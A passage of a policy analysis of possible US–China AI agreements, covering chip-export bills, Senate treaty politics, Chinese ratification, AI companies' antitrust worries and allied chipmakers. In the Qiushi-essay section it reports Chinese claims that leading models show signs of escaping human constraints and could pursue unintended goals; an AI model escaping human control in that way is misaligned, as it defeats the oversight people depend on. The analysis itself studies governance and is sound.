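The opponents' chances got much worse in November, after reports that a suspected Chinese intelligence operation had targeted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China called the accusation groundless, and no investigation has found that Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence or that Nvidia lost any secrets (IANS, *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs*, 2026). But Banks and Warren said the affair strengthened the case for their bill, and the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called for all three bills to pass.

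On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to put the three bills in the defence act. He was the last lawmaker whose approval House and Senate leaders needed, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a report that he had never before signalled support. He then opened a hearing at which Huang admitted that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. If advanced chips are going there, Scott said, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). His committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department grants the export licences, in case he fails to appear on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

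As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not published the final defence bill, and neither house had voted on it. Trump could threaten to veto it, but the threat would be weak. In December 2020 he vetoed that year's defence bill for other reasons, and Congress overrode him within ten days. During the hearing, Trump asked only that the investigation of Nvidia be "strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang be free to continue his work if it found nothing important, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

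### Seventeen senators ask for a deal

On 23 September, the day before Xi's state dinner in Washington, 17 senators wrote to Trump asking him to negotiate a formal agreement with China on advanced AI. They wanted standards for developing and testing models, monitoring of those models, human control over autonomous systems and "technological verification of any agreed upon terms". They argued that recent safety incidents had shown the danger to national and international infrastructure, and that rules made by the two countries would become the standard everywhere. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* contains the text of the letter.

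The seventeen senators who signed the letter are half the number needed to block a treaty and about a quarter of the number needed to approve one. This is the best count available, because the Senate has not voted on anything of this kind. The letter does not address the hard questions, and its signatories might disagree about how much computing power to allow or whether to let Chinese inspectors into an American data centre.

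The main argument against an agreement is that it might slow American companies down while Chinese ones carried on. Scott told the hearing that "losing this race is not an option", and that sitting it out was not an option either. He was talking about smuggling, not a treaty, but a senator who sees AI as a race with one winner will want very good evidence that China has stopped. The letter proposes verification as the answer. The 17 are therefore most likely to disagree with the colleagues they need about whether anyone can verify a limit on AI well enough.

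Other senators may think modest guardrails do too little. Warren said at the same hearing that the country needed to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and promised to fight for that in the next Congress. She might accept a hotline and some testing standards as a first step, or see them as an excuse to avoid stronger rules.

Her party will be better placed to press the point from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses after winning them in November's midterm elections. Warren is the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, and Maria Cantwell, who signed the letter, is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, so both are in line to lead committees that matter for AI. Warren said voters had "spoken loudly in favor of aggressive action". *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) is more cautious, finding that AI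 did not seem to decide many races beyond some local ones, but it judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Such legislation would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

The election probably widens the range of terms Congress would accept on guardrails and narrows it on chips. Schumer said in September that Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". The White House replied that its controls were the most rigorous in modern history and that Democrats had let technology flow abroad under Biden. After the Shenzhen meeting, analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new chip restrictions and the changing politics in Washington among the threats to the US–China truce.

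### What Trump could carry out without Congress

Trump can make most of the promises under discussion without asking anyone, but he would need new laws to keep the more ambitious ones.

| Promise | Could the president carry it out alone? | What he would need from Congress |
|---|---|---|
| An AI dialogue and incident channel | Yes | Only the money to run them |
| Human control of military decisions | Yes, by ordering the armed forces | Approval, if the promise is legally binding and militarily significant |
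| Sales of Blackwell chips to China | Yes today; no, while a ban is in force | A law lifting the ban |
| A pause in training by American companies, or a cap on their computing power | Probably not, unless they volunteer | A law |
| Foreign inspectors in private data centres | Only if the owners agree | A law that provides for search warrants |

The president's power over chips comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets him decide what technology may go abroad. He can use export rules to keep chips out of China or to block Chinese access to a model. But a company that trains a model in Texas for American customers is not exporting anything, and no statute clearly allows the president to tell it to stop. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. Companies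 would probably cite that ruling as soon as a compulsory pause in training began.

Biden's experience suggests that a president can get only limited AI rules from older laws, and that they may not last. His 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make companies report their largest training runs to the government. Trump revoked the order little more than a year later, in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished writing permanent rules. A ban would be much harder to fit into an old law than a reporting requirement.

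The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty can bind the United States internationally but is enforceable in American courts only if it takes effect as domestic law automatically or Congress passes a law to carry it out. A treaty capping computing power would therefore probably need approval from 67 senators and then an implementing law, which would need a majority in each house and 60 senators to end debate.

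The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how long the United States can take to put an arms treaty into effect. It allows international inspectors into private chemical plants, which makes it the closest precedent for inspecting data centres. The Senate approved it in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law implementing it until October 1998, and inspections of American companies did not begin until 2000. For three years the United States failed to comply with a treaty it had pressed other countries to join. Congress also required a warrant when a company refuses inspectors entry, and let the president turn down any inspection he thinks would threaten national security.

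A three-year delay was tolerable for chemical plants, but AI companies release several generations of models in that time. A promise to pause for six months would be worthless if Congress needed three years to make it enforceable. A government that wanted a quick agreement would have to rely on companies to comply voluntarily or get the law passed before signing.

A binding promise about military AI could also easily fall under the 1961 rule on arms limits. Nobody has tested whether the rule would cover a cap on civilian data centres, although the armed forces increasingly use the models that companies train there.

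### Analysis: a package of chips and guardrails

Trump might offer Xi chips in exchange for agreeing to AI guardrails. In Putnam's terms, the chips and the guardrails would divide American ratifiers differently.

Members of Congress range from hawks to doves on how tight chip controls should be, but hardly any complain that China is getting too few chips. Each concession on chips would therefore lose Trump votes and gain him almost none. On guardrails, some members would object that a deal restrains American companies too much and others that it restrains AI too little, much as Americans split over the Treaty of Versailles.

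An example with invented numbers shows why a package could fail where guardrails alone would pass.

| Senators | Modest guardrails | Guardrails with inspections | Modest guardrails plus chip sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 who want a deal and would accept chip sales | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 35 who want a deal but oppose chip sales | Yes | Yes | No |
| 15 who would accept only modest guardrails | Yes | No | No |
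| 10 who think modest guardrails are useless | No | Yes | No |
| 20 who oppose any limit on American companies | No | No | No |
| **Votes in favour** | **70** | **65** | **20** |

A treaty limited to modest guardrails gets more than the 67 votes it needs. Adding inspections wins over ten senators who wanted something stronger but loses fifteen others, so the treaty falls two votes short. Adding chip sales instead loses fifty supporters and leaves twenty. Sustaining a veto takes 34 senators, so if the House were equally hostile, Congress could block the package under a review law like the one it passed for the Iran deal.

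A unanimous House committee, sponsors from both parties and Scott's decision all suggest that Congress would reject a deal containing Blackwell chips. The claim that guardrails alone would pass has much weaker support, since it rests on 17 signatures and a guess about everyone else. Xi might also refuse guardrails if he gets nothing for them, which would prevent an agreement just as a Senate rejection would.

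Trump could avoid the first problem by making the guardrails a political commitment, which needs no vote, and letting the chip decision look separate. He can do that as long as he controls export licences. Once the AI Overwatch Act passes, he would need Congress to lift the ban on Blackwell chips, which would again link the chip decision to the guardrails.

### Analysis: would the ban help Trump with Xi?

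The AI Overwatch Act would constrain Trump in the way Schelling described. If Xi asked for Blackwell chips, Trump could truthfully say he had no power to sell them.

But constraints at home help a leader refuse requests, and on guardrails Trump would be the one making them, if he wants guardrails at all. He needs something to offer, and the ban would take away one possible offer without replacing it.

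How much Trump would lose depends on how badly Xi wants the chips, and the evidence is mixed. Chinese customs spent months blocking H200s that the US had already licensed, which suggests that China was not desperate for them. The American trade representative also said that chip controls did not come up at the May talks in Beijing. But the H200 is an older chip, so China may still want newer ones, and its embassy objected to all three bills. The MATCH Act may worry China most, because it would make it harder for China to build the factories it needs to stop relying on Nvidia.

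The ban would also forbid very little that Trump has said he intends to do. If it became law in December 2026, its first 18 months would end around June 2028. His "two or three years" would not start until November 2028, two months before he leaves office. He would lose the freedom to change his mind during a negotiation, but that freedom becomes less valuable as Blackwell ages, and Nvidia has already introduced Blackwell's successor.

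Trump might still be able to offer sales of older chips. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress has been able to overturn an executive decision such as a licence only by passing a measure that the president can veto. If the 30-day review of other chip sales works that way, Trump could preserve a licence with the support of 34 senators, enough to sustain a veto. Congress has had a similar procedure for foreign arms sales for decades but has never blocked a sale with it. Trump can also bargain with tariffs. The Shenzhen talks covered about $60 billion in reductions, according to BigGo Finance.

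A better-designed ban could let Trump refuse firmly and still have something to offer. Congress could let the president lift the ban if he certified that China had accepted guardrails and that the United States could verify them. The Jackson–Vanik amendment included a waiver of roughly this kind, but Brezhnev still rejected its terms, partly because Congress had set them in public. Xi might dislike a conditional ban for the same reason.

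### Analysis: who could endorse a deal, and for what?

Trump may find it hard to persuade senators that an agreement with a rival is safe, which should normally be easy for a Republican president, because many of them regard him as the dove on chips. Banks wrote his bill knowing that the White House had helped to defeat the last one. If Trump agreed to guardrails with Xi, hawks might suspect that he had done so to please Xi or to open the way for more chip sales. He might therefore have to offer senators something like the ratification premium that a Democrat has to offer for missile agreements.

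Trump would need an endorser who knows the subject and has nothing to gain from looking soft on China. Cotton fits best, since he chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee and wrote both the Chip Security Act and the 2015 letter to Iran's leaders. If he declared that an AI agreement was verifiable, his colleagues would have to take it seriously. For the same reasons, he would be very hard to win over. Banks and Ricketts might be easier, since each has a bill he wants to protect. Scott would have influence as a chairman until January, but he came late to the chip bills and is less obviously a specialist.

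To win approval in Congress, Trump would probably have to accept stricter chip controls by signing all three bills, perhaps with a longer ban. This would cost the American side little. At last quarter's rate, licensed sales to China would bring Nvidia a little under $10 billion a year, and the company has already stopped shipping and told investors to expect no revenue from there. By comparison, Obama promised $85 billion over ten years to get New START ratified.

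Moscow does not seem to have minded the weapons spending that Obama promised, but chip controls are aimed at China, whose signature Trump needs. Each concession to Cotton or Banks would therefore make the agreement worth less to Xi, and Trump could run out of terms that satisfy both Xi and the senators.

Some concessions to Congress would do less damage in Beijing. Funding to defend American networks against AI-assisted attacks would require nothing of Xi. The Chip Security Act might also be easier for him to accept than a longer sales ban, because it would let the United States locate chips without blocking legal purchases, although Chinese buyers may not welcome an American tracking system. Faisal reports that Nvidia took a step in this direction on 30 November, when it announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to install software that can track their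 processors for government audits. Chip tracking would also give inspectors a starting point if the two countries ever agreed to limit how many chips a company could use at once.

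## Consent to an AI deal from the Chinese Communist Party, companies and allies

Xi Jinping would not need a Senate vote to approve a limit on AI, but he would need officials, army officers and companies to carry it out. He and Trump would also depend on the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them.

### How China approves a treaty

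The treaty procedure law of the National People's Congress (NPC) Standing Committee, *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (1990), sets out China's basic rules. The State Council, China's cabinet, concludes treaties. The Standing Committee, which acts for the full legislature between its annual sessions, decides whether to ratify the important ones.

| Kind of agreement | Who approves it after signing |
|---|---|
| Political treaties, borders, extradition, anything that conflicts with Chinese law, anything the two sides agree must go to ratification | NPC Standing Committee |
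| Other agreements that need approval under State Council rules or by the two sides' choice | State Council |
| Everything else | Nobody; ministries only file or register it |

The law does not mention arms limits or AI. A simple agreement between ministries could set up an incident channel. A treaty that let foreign inspectors into data centres might conflict with China's laws on data security and state secrets, in which case it would need the Standing Committee's vote.

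Chinese negotiators must go back to the State Council if they want to make important changes to their side's approved draft. China follows the same procedure to leave a treaty as to join it, which is roughly the rule Harold Koh wanted for the United States.

The Party decides first. Since January 2023, officials have had to report treaties that affect vital national interests to the Party's Central Committee before concluding them, according to People's Daily Online's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). A limit on AI would almost certainly qualify. The Central Committee has about 200 full members and usually meets once a year, so the real decision would probably fall to the seven men on the Politburo Standing Committee and to the Party commissions on foreign affairs and the military, which Xi chairs. This approval is ratification in Putnam's sense, but it happens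 before China signs, and foreigners don't see the vote.

The later vote in the legislature can still be useful to the government. China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, and for years officials said that the legislature was considering it, but the Standing Committee has never ratified it. Few foreign analysts think its members are defying the Party. The usual explanation is that China is waiting for the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

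### Who could hold up a limit

Chinese officials rarely argue about arms control in public, so there is far less evidence about their views than about those of American senators.

China's military could demand an exemption for its own systems, as Soviet officers did for their naval tanks. It has not taken a public position on a US–China limit on AI. In September 2024, China declined to endorse guidelines on military AI that about 60 countries, including the United States, accepted at a conference in Seoul. Two months later, Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. These choices may mean that the generals will accept a narrow rule about nuclear weapons and little else, but the foreign ministry could have had its own reasons for both.

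Xi has also removed many senior officers. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the top general on the Central Military Commission. His successors are unlikely to confront Xi openly, as Marshal Grechko reportedly did when he shouted at Brezhnev over the telephone. But frightened officers might hide a programme that broke an agreement, and Xi could learn of it after the Americans did.

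The commerce and science ministries showed more of what they want on 16 October 2026, when they published a draft list of 40 technologies to ban or restrict for export, 23 of them in AI. They took comments until 15 November. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that companies could not export the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, or of AI agents that serve national defence. The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but does not cover giving foreigners access to one through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A consultant quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade* (2026) said that the draft's registration requirement would take effect immediately,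 even for exports already under way.

The ministries could use these rules to stop a company from releasing a model abroad, which an AI agreement might require. But the rules are meant to keep technology in the country, not to ensure safety. Officials who want to stop foreigners from learning how a model works will be reluctant to let American inspectors examine it.

China's local governments cannot sign treaties without special authority, but they find land and power for data centres, and many subsidize computing. They could overlook violations of a deal. In 2021 Beijing banned Bitcoin mining, which also needs buildings full of computers and a lot of electricity. China's measured share of global mining fell to zero that summer but was back above 20 percent by September, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which suspected that miners were operating in secret. These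 figures are rough because miners can disguise their location. Training a leading AI model would be harder to hide, since it takes many thousands of advanced chips working together.

### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published Qing Yuan's (青原, 2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"). Qing Yuan writes that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid improvement, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan adds that no country can handle such risks alone.

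Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs (2026) reports his view in *Trump on superintelligence* but cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own opinion, and that the essay does not call for slowing down.

The essay's proposals are much milder than its warnings. Qing Yuan wants safety "red lines" that nobody may cross, but also room for industry to experiment and freedom for each country to set its own regulations. Qing Yuan suggests that governments build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. According to the essay, distrust between the great powers makes progress difficult in areas such as joint risk assessment and controls on military AI, and export controls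 are partly to blame for that distrust.

The warning partly continued earlier policy. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) cites an official safety framework that says AI may show a self-accelerating trend. According to The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026), Xi said at the White House that month that AI's development should always be under human control, while Trump had just posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is".

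All this makes it easier for a Chinese official to argue for an incident channel or a rule about human control without sounding disloyal. There is no comparable sign that the Party would accept a cap on AI training.

### Can Xi blame anyone at home?

Putnam doubted that an entrenched dictator could convincingly claim to be constrained by pressure at home, and the Trieste talks of 1954 fit his view well. The Italians gained by pointing to their government's weakness, but the Yugoslav negotiator later played down the difficulty of persuading angry Slovenes, because the government, meaning Tito, "can always influence public opinion if it wants to".

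Xi looks like a clear example of an entrenched ruler. He had the presidency's term limit abolished in 2018, took a third term as Party leader in 2022 and filled the top posts with allies. If he told Trump that the Politburo would never accept inspections, Trump would have little reason to believe him.

However, a leader needs this excuse only if he is willing to concede more than he admits. Suppose Xi is country B in the earlier example, and his ratifiers would accept a deal at 30. If Xi himself will sign nothing below 50, then B's limit is 50, and he does not need to blame his ratifiers. But he would have difficulty proving this, since a leader whose real limit was 30 would also claim 50.

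Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, describes how an authoritarian government can use street protests against a foreign country to prove its position to that country. Allowing protests is dangerous because the crowd may turn on its own government for being weak, and breaking them up is politically damaging. A government that allows them therefore shows that it is under pressure and makes any concession more damaging for itself, while one that stops them shows that it is willing to give up some popularity to get along.

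Beijing handled protests differently in Weiss's two cases involving the United States. In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. Beijing allowed large protests, and crowds threw stones at the American embassy. In April 2001, an American EP-3 spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, killing the Chinese pilot, and then landed on Hainan. This time the government forbade students to demonstrate. An aide to the American ambassador recalled that Chinese officials kept saying the incident should not become a major affair. The two sides negotiated the crew's release. Weiss found that Beijing's handling of the protests affected what Americans believed about China's resolve.

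Her book, *Powerful Patriots*, also covers anti-Japanese protests. In a review, Zuo lists protests that the government permitted in 1985, 2005, 2010 and 2012, and others that it repressed in the 1990s and late 2000s.

The signal works only if a flexible government is less likely to allow protests than a constrained one. In the earlier take-it-or-leave-it example, A concedes 50 only if it is more than two-thirds sure that B is truly strict. Suppose A starts at even odds:

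| | Strict B allows protests | Flexible B allows protests | A's belief that B is strict, after seeing protests | A's offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests are dangerous | 80% of the time | 20% of the time | 80% | 50 |
| Protests are easy to control | 80% of the time | 60% of the time | 57% | 30 |

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why better policing can weaken a government's bargaining position. If a government can safely start and stop protests, they are weak evidence that public opinion limits what it can concede.

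Some of the protesters suspected that the government was using them. In a 2014 interview with *The Diplomat*, Jessica Chen Weiss quotes an activist who said "the government uses us when it suits their purpose" and suppresses them when it doesn't. He thought this let Beijing play the "public opinion card" against Japan. Weiss accepts that selective tolerance has made people cynical, at home and abroad, but she denies that the state simply manufactures the anger. She and Jeremy Wallace studied 377 anti-Japanese protests in 208 of 287 Chinese cities. They argue that the public's readiness to mobilize and local officials' fear of unrest help explain where protests happened.

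Public opinion can also constrain the government without protests. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe 2019) reports two survey experiments in China about territorial disputes. People disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, so Chinese leaders can lose public approval by backing down. But people approved of vague threats that the government didn't carry out. According to PoliSciData, a summary of the research, approval also rose when propaganda linked restraint now to success later. A government that can persuade its public to accept restraint has a weaker claim that public opinion prevents it from compromising.

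The two American crises in Weiss's book differed in more than the protests. China held 24 American crew members in 2001, which gave it leverage it did not have in 1999. Her cases also end in 2012, the year Xi became Party leader. China has seen no comparable wave of anti-foreign street protests since then, so Xi has hardly used protests as a signal.

Nationalist protests would be an odd signal for China to use over AI. Crowds protested over a bombed embassy and disputed islands, but it is hard to imagine them protesting over a cap on computing power. A deal that looked like surrender to American chip controls might anger nationalists, but Xi could present it as China leading the world on safety.

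Public pressure can influence Xi. In late 2022 people in several cities protested against his strict Covid controls, and within weeks the government dropped most of them. The protests were probably not the only reason, because the virus was already spreading too fast to contain. But a limit on AI training would not disrupt daily life as those controls had for nearly three years.

### What Xi's power does to his promises

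Xi's control at home should make an AI deal easier to reach but give him a slightly worse share of it. Putnam pointed out that a popular leader has a larger win-set. Trump should therefore want Xi to be strong at least until they sign the deal.

Xi can order ministries to carry out a deal at once, without waiting for a law like the one the United States needed for chemical weapons inspections. But no court or legislature in China would stop him from changing his mind later. The rule that leaving a treaty takes the same steps as joining it does little to constrain him, because he can arrange the vote.

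The closest precedent for an AI deal is Xi's promise to Obama in September 2015 that neither government would steal commercial secrets by hacking. The security company FireEye reported the next year that intrusions by China-based groups had fallen sharply, although the fall began in mid-2014, before the promise. Xi was reorganizing the army at the time, which may have helped him curb officers who were hacking for profit. In November 2018, after relations had soured, a senior official at the US National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. If he was right, the breach looks more like voluntary defection than a failure to control subordinates. An AI deal would face the same risk, because the next quarrel over trade or Taiwan would tempt Xi to drop it.

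Xi has one advantage over an American president in that he has no fixed date for leaving office, while Trump must leave in January 2029. But Xi is 73 and has named no successor. Beijing has more reason than Washington to worry that the next American election will undo a deal, while Washington has to worry that Xi will change his mind or die suddenly.

### Companies as ratifiers

A limit on training works only if the companies that train models obey it. American companies have already made some promises. On 29 September 2026 the White House secured a voluntary safety agreement with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that these five and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal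 safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

Each company can do those things by itself. Slowing down is harder to promise because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. It will want those rivals to make the same promise, but such an agreement among competitors can break antitrust law.

Chatbot subscribers have already sued four AI companies, claiming that the companies' public support for slowing AI development amounts to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). The suit may fail, since executives can say similar things without having agreed to anything, but it gives company lawyers a reason to object to any joint promise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety,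 while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

A request from Trump might not protect the companies from antitrust suits. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up prices, and held that tacit approval from officials gave them no immunity. The Defense Production Act is a better option, because it gives companies a defence for acting under a voluntary agreement that the government has formally approved. But nobody has tried such an agreement for a slowdown, and Congress wrote the act to help companies produce more. A law ordering the pause would protect them best, but Trump would have to get it through Congress.

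Voluntary promises also depend on every company keeping them. If ten developers each have a 95 percent chance of complying, and their choices are independent, the chance that all ten comply is about 60 percent. In practice their choices aren't independent, because one company's breach gives the others an excuse to break their own promises, so compliance could collapse quickly.

Thorbecke cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China, but only a few developers could break a limit on the largest training runs. The Chinese government has more power over these developers than the US government has over American companies. Developers must register public chatbots with the internet regulator, and in 2020 officials halted the share sale of Jack Ma's Ant Group two days before trading was due to start.

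The companies would still lose a lot. Zhou Li's (周力, 2026) *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From Technological Change to Global Governance") describes how Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu compete by publishing their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. Anyone can download the models and run them without paying for a licence, and using them costs a fraction of the price of comparable closed American models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and ranked fourth of 189 models in one independent comparison.

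A rule against releasing powerful models would directly undercut this strategy, and it would come too late for models already downloaded. The developers also have a safety argument for openness. The Straits Times reports that they promote open models partly because security teams can inspect and modify them.

A limit on using AI to improve AI might meet even more resistance. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. Neither company has said how it would respond to an international limit. They would probably not openly refuse an order from Xi, but they could lobby for a definition of self-improvement that excluded their own work.

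### The allies who make the chips

European governments could obstruct Reagan's missile plan in 1986 because American forces depended on their bases. A limit on computing power would similarly depend on the countries that make chips.

| Government | What its companies supply | How it has responded to American demands |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips | Kept those machines from China; required licences for some older ones from September 2023 and added more in 2024 |
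| Japan | Chipmaking equipment and materials | Restricted 23 types of equipment from July 2023 |
| South Korea | Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the fast memory that AI chips need | Sought exemptions for its companies' factories in China |
| Taiwan | TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips | Put China's Huawei and SMIC on an export control list in June 2025; refused that autumn to move half its chip production to the United States |

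These governments have mostly gone along with Washington, but slowly and on their own terms. In November 2022 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said her country would not copy the American rules one for one. Two months later the Dutch and the Japanese agreed to their own versions, neither of which mentioned China by name.

Allies' consent would be given partly under American pressure. ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington can claim the right to restrict them itself, and under the MATCH Act it would do so if the Dutch and Japanese governments did not act in time. South Korean chipmakers need American permission to send equipment to their own Chinese factories. In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would end their open-ended permission, and later replaced it with annual licences.

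A bargain between Trump and Xi could strain this arrangement. If Trump let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China in return for guardrails, the Dutch and the Japanese might reasonably ask why their own companies should keep giving up machine sales at Washington's request. If the deal capped computing power instead, the two leaders would need production records from Taiwan and South Korea to know how many chips existed, and neither government has taken part in the talks.

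Some allies worry about deals made over their heads, though the evidence is mostly about security, not AI. Japan remembers July 1971, when Prime Minister Sato learned of Nixon's planned trip to China only minutes before Nixon announced it. In November 2025, while China and Japan were quarrelling over Taiwan, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Trump had advised Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, not to provoke Beijing. Her government denied it. A month earlier, before Trump met Xi in South Korea, Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, had to tell reporters that he was not worried about Trump abandoning the island.

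Taiwan has the most to lose, because Xi wants concessions on its status as well as access to chips. Taiwan could not veto a US–China agreement on AI, but TSMC makes the chips that such an agreement would have to count. Taiwan's government would have little reason to help enforce a deal it thought had traded away its security.
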